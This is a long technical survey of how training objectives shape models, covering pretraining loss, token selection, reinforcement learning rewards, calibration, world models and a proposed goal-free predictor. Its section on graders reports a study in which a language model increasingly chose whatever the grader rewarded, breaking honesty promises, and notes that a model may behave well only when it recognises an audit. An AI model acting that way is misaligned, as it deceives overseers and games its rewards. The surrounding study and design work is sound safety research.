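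Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post by the evaluator METR, examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that improvement in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much, so a given fall in loss evidently doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the opposite case, in which loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress between them came from later training.

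He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, which makes average losses per token hard to compare. If a model's total loss on a passage is 40 nats, its average loss per token is 1.6 nats when the passage has 25 tokens and 2.0 when it has 20, although the model predicts the text equally well. Ivanov avoided this problem by adjusting for the tokenizer.

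A very capable model can have infinite log loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but few users would be much worse off.

### Training on selected tokens

If tokens differ in usefulness, a developer can leave the less useful ones out of the loss. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rho-1*. They first tracked the loss on individual tokens during ordinary training. About half of the tokens had a low loss from start to finish, and only 26% became much easier to predict. The loss stayed high on 11% and rose on the remaining 12%.

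Their method, selective language modeling, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text.
2. For each token $x_t$ in the main collection, compute the excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model.
3. Update the model using only the tokens with the highest excess loss, such as the top 60% in each batch.

A high excess loss means that the model can still learn to predict the token better, since the reference model already does. A random serial number is hard for both models to predict, so its excess loss is low and training skips it. Skipped tokens remain in the input because the model needs them to predict later ones.

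On 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, this method raised average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by more than 16 percentage points over ordinary training, and reached ordinary training's accuracy five to ten times faster. After further training on worked solutions, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 51.8% of the competition problems in the MATH collection. This matched DeepSeekMath, which was trained on 500 billion tokens. On 80 billion tokens of general text, the average gain over 15 tasks was 6.8 points.

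The reference text determines what counts as relevant, and selection also gives up the guarantee that training pushes the model toward the true probabilities. Whether a token enters the loss depends on which token came next, much like scoring forecasts only on flood days. Suppose a simplified version trains on every token with a positive excess loss. The next word is "closed" 70% of the time and "open" otherwise, but the reference model gives "closed" 90%. As long as the model in training gives "closed" less than 90%, only the "closed" cases have a positive excess loss, so training raises that probability. Above 90%, only the "open" cases do, so training lowers it. The model therefore settles at the reference model's 90% instead of the true 70%. Selecting a fixed share of each batch reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

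Later work mostly gives tokens different weights instead of dropping them. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) gave more weight to tokens on which a long-context model and a short-context model disagreed. This improved the trained model's use of long documents, even when the short-context model was much smaller. Fang and colleagues also got better results on long documents by giving key tokens more weight. Both gains were on a known kind of task, so they don't show that unequal weights are better for a model trained with no particular use in mind.

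### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The stage after pretraining drops the text and scores the model's own answers. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a grader gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, a comparison with a known solution, or a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Two wordings that get the same reward count as equally good, so the objective is task-relevant.

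In a common version, the model answers each prompt several times. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one of four answers is right, it has a weight of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

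Pretraining helps with this problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a right answer in only 0.4% of its groups of four, while one that succeeds once in ten has a right answer in 34% of them. Rewards also provide little information, since a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying knowledge that later training lets the model use. Reconstruction has a similar role in Dreamer.

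This scheme gives every token in an answer the same weight, whether it is filler or part of a decisive step. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Shenzhi Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) updated the model only on the 20% of tokens where it had been least certain what to write next. These tend to be the points where the reasoning can branch. A model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and one with 32 billion scored 11 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition. Training only on the other 80% gave clearly worse results.

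### Rewards for confidence and forecasts

A right-or-wrong reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for a justified answer, so the model has no reason to report its uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ with its answer and add a Brier score, which is proper:

$$r=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

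$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected score is highest at confidence $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the model gains nothing by giving an easy wrong answer and reporting low confidence in it.

Log loss would create that incentive. With the reward $z+z\ln q+(1-z)\ln(1-q)$, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets at most −0.07 on average, when the stated confidence is also 60%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0. The model would therefore get a higher average reward by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

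Damani and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. On mathematics problems, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Accuracy was about the same with both methods.

The answer to a forecasting question is itself a probability, so it needs no separate grade, and the reward is minus its Brier score. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 110,000 questions, most of them synthetic. The questions were about events that had already happened but that the model didn't know about, which also prevented it from influencing the outcomes. The average of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score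 of 0.193 on new questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. It was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024, and better calibrated.

They had to change one standard algorithm, GRPO, which divides the rewards for each question by their spread. That step can spoil a proper score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model tries forecasts of 60% and 80%. The 80% forecast scores better by 0.12 if the event happens and worse by 0.28 if it doesn't, so the two are equal on average. After dividing by the spread, whichever forecast scores better gets the same credit whether or not the event happens. The 80% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

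In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions generated from news reports. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

### When the grader stands in for the task

Forecasts are checked against what happens, but most rewards come from a grader that only approximates what the developer wants. Suppose the grader is right on 98 of 100 training tasks, and the tests for the other two have a flaw that a cheating program can exploit. A model that does the work as intended passes 98, while one that does whatever the grader accepts passes 100. Training favors the second model, although the two behave the same way on nearly every task.

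Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning has this effect. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Their method works as follows:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another.
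2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style in question.

If $R_1$ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader likes the style, and $R_2$ the rate in the copy that believes the grader dislikes it, the measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

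A positive value means that the model favors the grader's preference. The other party must have the opposite preference. Otherwise, a model that tends to please users might adopt the grader's style because the grader's preference suggests that users like it too. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

Over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from the rounded rates.

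| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version therefore mostly acted in whichever way it believed would score well, honestly or dishonestly, regardless of what its developer wanted. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it was given any of the documents.

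In the two-road example, many different lines led to the same decisions. Similarly, as long as the grader and the developer agree, a model that pursues the task and one that pursues the grade get the same reward, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart. Where the grader and the developer disagree, the model that pursues the grade gets the higher reward. Pretraining has less of this problem because its target is existing text, not somebody's judgment of the model's work.

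It is unclear how general the effect is. It varied between sets of tasks, and the models didn't always recall what the documents had taught them. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Training a model to cheat does seem to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a copy trained to exploit flawed tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

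Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining loss would make this worse, because companies would compensate with more reinforcement learning on weaker base models. As 机器之心 reports, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and heavy optimization can amplify a flaw in the rewards of any of them. Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, and a model that had learned to do whatever earns a high grade would also behave well in an audit.

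## How the range of tasks decides how much must be modelled

People who pretrain a language model don't know what its users will ask for. This is a good practical reason to score the model on every token, because each new kind of task makes a few more details of the data worth predicting. With enough different tasks, only a model that gets everything right is adequate for all of them, and the task-relevant objective then has the same solution as the full-observation likelihood objective.

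### The shrinking set of models

The road in the earlier example leads to the north car park 70% of the time, the south car park 10% of the time and a jam 20% of the time. For a driver who values both car parks at 10 and a jam at 0, a model only has to get the 20% right and can split the other 80% between the car parks in any way. If the model must also serve a courier with a parcel for the north car park, who values it at 10 and everything else at 0, it has to get the 70% right too, which leaves only the true forecast. A third driver who values the north car park at 20, the south at 10 and a jam at 0 adds no further requirement, because those values are the sum of the other two drivers' values.

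Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this for value-equivalent models, which give the same Bellman updates as the true one for a chosen set of policies and functions. Suppose the rewards are known and the environment has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them a combination of the others, the number of free dimensions left in the transition model is at most

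$$|S|\left(|S||A|-mk\right).$$

With 10 states and 2 actions, a model has 180 free numbers, nine for each of the 20 pairs of state and action. If it must agree with the true model on five value functions under two policies, such as always choosing one action and always choosing the other, at most 100 dimensions of possible models remain. Ten functions leave 0, so only the true model remains. These bounds ignore the fact that probabilities add up to one. With that constraint included, five functions leave 80 dimensions, and nine are enough to identify the true model as long as no combination of them is constant. With a single policy, even ten functions leave up to 100 dimensions, since they don't constrain what the other action does.

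The convergence is slow in large environments because each new function removes only one degree of freedom per state and action. An environment with a million states therefore requires about a million independent functions, and few real agents will face that many unrelated tasks.

The tasks also have to differ in what they reward, because a wide range of behavior does not force a model towards completeness the way a wide range of goals does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that only have to give the right value function for each policy under one fixed reward. Many models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every possible policy. If the driver's reward never depends on the inn's wallpaper, neither does the value of any way of driving, so a model can be completely wrong about the wallpaper and still qualify. Planning with any model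 that qualifies still leads to a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can just react to it. Conant and Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970, with a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this theorem proves much less than its name suggests. It shows only that a good regulator's action is a fixed function of the state, and that function could give the same action in every state.

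Their own theorem starts from competence at many goals. It assumes the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
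- The agent's policy is deterministic. On every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

There is no assumption about how the agent works or how anyone trained it. Suppose an observer wants to know the chance that the road leads to the north car park. The observer can find it from the agent's choices alone:

1. Give the agent a goal with two options. In both, it must take the road $N$ times, returning to the start after each trip. One option succeeds if it reaches the north car park more than $k$ times, the other if it does so at most $k$ times.
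2. Require a different opening action for each option, so that the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing.
3. Start with a small $k$ and raise it until the agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$".
4. Divide that $k$ by $N$.

A perfect agent always pursues the more likely option, so it switches at the median number of arrivals. If the true chance is 70% and $N$ is 10, the chance of at most six arrivals is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent switches at seven and the estimate is 0.7. An agent with $\delta=0.5$ can make mistakes when the options are fairly close in probability, and might switch at six, seven or eight.

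A goal with $N$ trips has $n=2N+1$ subgoals, and the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a probability $P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the 70% road and 100 trips, the limit is 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.145 for one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could. With 10,000 trips, the limit for the weaker agent falls to 0.0145. So even a low success rate implies an accurate model, provided the agent maintains that rate on goals with 20,001 subgoals.

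The procedure works for the same reason that a proper score can be split into decisions with different thresholds. Raising $k$ steps through such thresholds one by one. The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the required set is small but unusual. Few people would ask for at most 69 arrivals in 100 trips, and an agent could be good at ordinary errands while failing at goals like this.

The estimate can also miss rare events. If a bridge collapses on 0.5% of crossings, the chance of no collapse in 100 crossings is 61%. A perfect agent therefore pursues "at most zero" collapses from the start, and the estimated probability of collapse is zero. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need not learn such transitions, though these may be the ones that matter most to a driver.

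A separate theorem shows that an agent need not have a model at all if it only has to reach goals with its next move. To choose well, it needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If two roads are equally likely to lead to the car park, either choice is optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the chance from the choice. One-step decisions can reveal a probability when the relative harm of the two errors varies, but these goals involve only success and failure.

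The theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The model is complete because the theorem allows goals about every state, including details such as wallpaper if they are part of the state.

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error of the probabilities recovered by a simpler version of the procedure. For comparison, the possible outcomes of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2.

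| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average, which suggests that the theorem's strict assumption isn't essential. But these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model ends up with one.

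### MuZero on unfamiliar policies

MuZero is a test of the converse, because it learns its model while pursuing a single goal. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on a deterministic LunarLander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual reward.

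The predictions for an agent's own current behavior were almost exact over a step or two and got steadily worse up to the longest sequences tested (ten steps in cartpole and LunarLander, five in Breakout). The researchers also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in cartpole and four in the other games, or 256 sequences in each game. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error. In cartpole and LunarLander, models saved early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies the same agents learned later. A planner can't find the better policy using such a model, because the model doesn't assign that policy a high value.

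MuZero copes by searching mostly among familiar actions. When its search considers an action $a$, it adds a bonus to the estimated value:

$$c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the network gives a familiar action a probability of 90% and an unfamiliar one 1%. After 50 trials, 49 of them on the familiar action, the familiar action's bonus is 0.16. The unfamiliar action's bonus is only 0.09, even though the search has never tried it. If both actions had a probability of 50%, the untried one would have a bonus of 4.4 and the search would try it next.

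He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving all actions equal probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model.

| Game | Learned model, no guidance | Learned model, with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Partial success, far below the true model | Beats the policy network alone |
| LunarLander | Fails | Beats the policy network alone |
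| Breakout | Fails | Doesn't beat the policy network alone |

With guidance, planning in the learned model still improved the policy much less than planning in the true one. The researchers suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving its networks a richer way to represent values, and less by simulating the game. The planning test was hard, though, because it required planning up to 128 steps ahead in LunarLander with a model that had been unrolled for only ten steps in training.

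### Forecasts that serve a family of losses

A forecaster can aim to serve a stated family of users, which means handling more than one task but not every task. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a bridge is closed at 5% on half of all days and 35% on the rest, when the true chances are 15% and 25%. A driver who tries to cross a closed bridge loses 10, and one driver loses 2 by taking a detour. That driver crosses on the 5% days and detours on the others, expecting to lose 1.25 a day on average, but really loses 1.75. Another driver, who loses 3 by detouring, does so on the 35% days, although crossing would lose only 2.5 on average. Raising the low forecasts by 10 percentage points and lowering the high ones by 10 makes them calibrated, which corrects the first driver's expected loss and the second driver's choice.

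With many possible outcomes, full calibration takes too much data. If a model forecasts the probabilities of seven skin conditions, rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible forecasts, and the outcomes have to match each one. A collection of 10,000 images has about one image for each. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for less. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the forecast for case $X$, $\hat Y$ an outcome drawn from that forecast, $Y$ the real outcome and $\delta$ a rule for choosing an action from a forecast. A forecaster is decision calibrated for users with $K$ actions if

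$$\mathbb E\left[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\right]=\mathbb E\left[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\right]$$

for every loss $\ell$ over $K$ actions and every rule $\delta$ that is optimal for some such loss. Each user can then work out the average loss in advance, and can't do better by acting on the forecasts as if they had someone else's loss.

The method looks for the way of sorting forecasts into $K$ groups, one per action, that gives the largest average errors. It shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's error and repeats. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, it stops within about $K/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, whereas full calibration can need exponentially many. This reduction depends on the tolerance. Two ways of sorting can differ in a single forecast, so requiring zero average error in every group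 would require every forecast to be right. But an error in one rare forecast hardly changes anyone's average loss, so the method can leave it uncorrected when errors within the tolerance are allowed.

On the skin images, with 500 random loss functions over three actions, about five rounds brought expected and actual losses much closer together. Decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The method still helped somewhat with 1,000 kinds of image, using 40,000 images for recalibration. Finding the worst grouping is also difficult. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, and Zhao's team used a smooth approximation. Decision calibration ensures that forecasts are honest, but they may still be uninformative. For example, a forecaster that ignores the case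 and always reports the overall frequencies is decision calibrated.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, add a standard of performance. Let $\mathcal L$ be a family of losses and $\mathcal C$ a class of rules that turn features into actions. A predictor $f$ is an omnipredictor if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family, some function $k_\ell$ of the forecast alone satisfies

$$\mathbb E\left[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))\right]\ \le\ \min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E\left[\ell(y,c(x))\right]+\epsilon.$$

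The forecaster trains once, and each user converts the forecasts with $k_\ell$, without seeing the data. In practice, $k_\ell$ gives almost exactly the action the user would take if the forecasts were true.

Training on one loss doesn't achieve this. Suppose an outcome is 0 with a probability of 40% and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45), and absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.83. Knowing one of these numbers isn't enough to calculate the other. The same problem arises with yes-or-no events. Suppose the chance that the bridge is closed is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, where both features lie between 0.1 and 1. A driver who detours when that chance is above 50% needs the dividing line $x_2=x_1$, while one who detours when it is above 20% needs $x_2=4x_1$. An omnipredictor for the class $\{x_1,x_2\}$ comes close to the lowest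 possible loss for both drivers.

Gopalan and colleagues get omnipredictors from multicalibration, a condition from research on fairness. Within each group of cases that share a forecast, the forecast must match the actual frequency, and no rule $c$ in the class may have more than a small covariance $\alpha$ with the outcome. Varying the action within a group according to $c$ is then little better than varying it at random, which never helps when the loss is convex. A single action for the whole group is therefore about as good as $c$. The argument requires convex losses that don't change too steeply, and the researchers show that it fails for some others.

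The amount of data needed depends on the class of rules and the precision, not on the number of losses in the family. As a rough guide, checking one yes-or-no rule takes about 100 cases per group for a covariance within 0.05, and about 2,500 for one within 0.01. With 20 groups, that is 2,000 or 50,000 cases. Numerical outcomes are harder because a single probability no longer describes them, and *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) notes that predicting the whole distribution isn't a compact solution. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) reports that later work has looked for more efficient methods than multicalibration.

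Omniprediction can allow a broad family of losses because its forecasts only have to perform as well as the best rule in $\mathcal C$, which may be far from the best possible rule.

### Planning for unknown tasks

These results give some support to the view that an agent whose future tasks are unknown should model everything. Zhu argues that an agent that must work in many environments needs reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, but adds that a world model needn't capture every aspect of its environment.

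Limited capacity forces a choice in any case. The navigation model, for example, can store either the wallpaper's color or the state of the bridge. Storing the state of the bridge saves the driver 0.8 per trip. If the task on some trips is instead to name the wallpaper's color, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, storing the color saves 0.5 on those trips. Storing the color is then the better choice only if those trips make up more than 62% of the total, but likelihood training stores it however common they are. Uncertainty about future tasks is a reason to average over the plausible ones, which rate-distortion theory can do with a suitable distortion function. Log loss is one such average and a reasonable default for someone who has no idea what the tasks will be, but most developers have some idea.

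Experiments with MuZero partly support both approaches. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels. It scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a loss for reconstructing images raised the score to 0.57, a contrastive loss raised it to 0.63, and a loss for predicting its own future latent states raised it to 0.64. With only ten training levels per game, the extra losses hardly helped.

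The results were different on new tasks. The researchers trained agents to control a simulated robot arm on 10 or 45 tasks, then tested them on tasks with unseen rewards. Without further practice, MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after training on 10 tasks and 17.7% after training on 45. MuZero with image reconstruction succeeded 25.0% and 18.5% of the time. After 10 million steps of practice on the new tasks, the agents with reconstruction were 3 to 5 percentage points ahead of those without it, but they had done no better over the whole practice period.

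Anand and colleagues suggest that the data may be part of the reason, since all of it came from agents pursuing the training tasks. A likelihood objective counts every observation in the data, but it can't make up for missing observations of things the agents had no reason to try.

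## What a task-trained prediction tells a human reader

Forecasts guide decisions, but people also read them for the numbers themselves. A driver wants to know when they will arrive, and an engineer testing a navigation program compares its predicted travel times with the actual ones. Training a predictor for decisions doesn't ensure that those numbers are accurate.

### Numbers without units

Suppose two roads cost 1 and 0.9. A prediction of (10, 9) has no SPO loss (the extra cost compared with the best route), because that loss doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. For any positive number $k$,

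$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(k\hat c,c)=\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\hat c,c).$$

A program could overstate every travel time tenfold without increasing this loss. On the 5-by-5 grid of roads, it could also add the same amount to every section's time without increasing it. Every route there has eight sections, so adding 100 to each section adds 800 to every route and leaves their order the same.

The driver therefore can't compare the predicted time with a 30-minute train ride, or follow a rule such as "stay at home if the trip takes over an hour". Training with SPO+, the usual substitute for the SPO loss, doesn't necessarily fix this. For these two roads, SPO+ only requires a large enough gap between the predicted times, in the right direction, so predicting (1000, 1) scores as well as predicting the true times.

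Some methods, such as the networks Liu describes, avoid false forecasts by going directly from features to a decision. If the decision is a route, users see no predicted travel times that they could misread, but they can check only the route itself.

The latent states of a value-trained model such as MuZero are harder still to read. Each is a set of numbers that only the model's own networks use. If someone scrambled or rescaled the numbers and adjusted the networks to match, every predicted reward, value and policy would stay the same, so no single number has to represent a position or a speed. Two situations that look different can share a latent state if they call for the same actions and lead to the same rewards. A predicted state may also match no situation that ever occurs, like the state worth 1.2 that represented a gamble between 0 and 2. Dreamer's decoder at least turns a latent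 state into a picture that a person can compare with the camera image.

### Optimistic models

A wrong scale does no harm to the decision the model was trained for. Some training objectives go further and favor a model that is wrong about what will happen. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train a model of the environment and a policy together on one objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward. Let $p(\tau)$ be the real probability of a sequence of events $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ its total reward, which must be positive. If nothing limits the model, the bound is highest for

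$$q^*(\tau)=p(\tau)\,\frac{R(\tau)}{\bar R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the real average reward. This model makes each sequence more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a one-step trip earns 10 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5.5. The best model under this objective gives the good outcome a probability of $0.5\times10/5.5$, or 91%, and someone who took that at face value would expect to earn 9.2.

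The objective replaces the reward $R$ with $\ln R+\ln(p/q)$, which penalizes outcomes that the model makes too likely. This is $\ln10+\ln(0.5/0.91)$ for the good outcome and $\ln1+\ln(0.5/0.09)$ for the bad one, and both equal $\ln5.5$. The corrected total therefore gives the right average reward even though the model's forecast of the trip is wrong.

In a small grid world, random noise pushed the agent in every direction with equal probability, but the learned model predicted that it would push mostly towards the goal. An agent trained with this model solved the task faster than one trained with the exact model. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. That task has no randomness, so in theory the model should have been exact. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limited capacity.

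On the robot tasks they also dropped the correction from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration. The agent planned for the ordinary reward in an optimistic model, so the guarantee no longer applied. But on a drawer-opening task, an agent with a maximum-likelihood model had less accurate value estimates than this agent, perhaps because its policy exploited the model's mistakes.

### What a test can miss

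Someone who tests a system only by its decisions can't find errors that don't change those decisions. Suppose a bridge is closed 15% of the time on dry days and 40% on wet ones. At the earlier costs (10 for crossing a closed bridge, 2 for a detour), the driver should detour when the chance of closure exceeds 20%. A model that reports 1% on dry days and 90% on wet ones passes every test of its decisions, because it leads to the same choices as the correct probabilities.

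Then a new road cuts the cost of a detour to 1, which lowers the threshold to 10%. The driver should now detour on dry days too, but a driver who relies on the reported 1% will still take the bridge, at an expected cost of 1.5 instead of 1. With the true forecasts, the driver would have chosen correctly under both sets of costs.

Comparing the forecasts with actual closures would reveal the error, but this is of limited use if the forecasts were never meant to match them. If a broken sensor makes the forecasts drift, the new error is hard to tell from the errors they already had.

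The evidence on reuse is mixed. In the hospital study by Futoma and colleagues, the patient model trained on decisions alone was the only one that stopped working when the goal changed. But when Eysenbach and colleagues reused their optimistic model for other tasks in the grid world, it sped up learning on some similar tasks and didn't slow it on dissimilar ones. An agent that keeps acting in the real environment can find out where its model is wrong, but someone who only reads the model's forecasts can't find out that way.

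### A predictor kept apart from goals

Yoshua Bengio, who argued in 1997 for training a trading system on its profits, now argues for a predictor with no goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to give the probability of an answer to a question. The system could help scientists, or serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before an AI agent acts. They worry that training for outcomes can give a system unintended aims, such as self-preservation. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and propose increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

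This is two-stage training, with the stages kept apart for safety. The predictor estimates what each action would lead to, and separate code, which people can inspect, uses those estimates to choose an action.

Ordinary language-model training maximizes likelihood but doesn't meet the requirements. A model that predicts text learns what people would write, including their mistakes and motives. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, adds that later training to please users makes a model sensitive to the effects of its own answers.

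Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more formal design:

1. A program labels the training data. Measurements, results of computations and proofs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a certain source made a certain statement.
2. The predictor also has to give a probability that each recorded claim is true. Users can then ask whether something is true, and not only what people say about it.
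3. Training minimizes an objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and the fixed data.
4. No step of training may reward a predictor for the effects of its answers.
5. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit.

The fourth requirement matters even for log loss. Suppose a fuel shortage has a 10% chance of happening, but a public forecast of 95% would cause enough panic buying to make 95% correct. The 10% forecast has an expected log loss of 0.33, and the self-fulfilling 95% forecast has 0.20. If developers selected predictors by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be, they would favor the one that causes shortages. Training on a fixed set of past data avoids this, because no forecast can change the outcomes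 it is scored against. The predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing a forecast, because the design treats publication as an action whose consequences the predictor must predict.

The main safety result bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far despite the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\mathrm{bad}}\,R_{\mathrm{shell}}.$$

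$R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by loss. $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ limits how much training can raise that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Nobody can compute either directly.

In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The researchers say the theorem doesn't assume independence, which would be a poor assumption because a predictor that underestimates the danger of one style of conversation would make the same mistake with every user.

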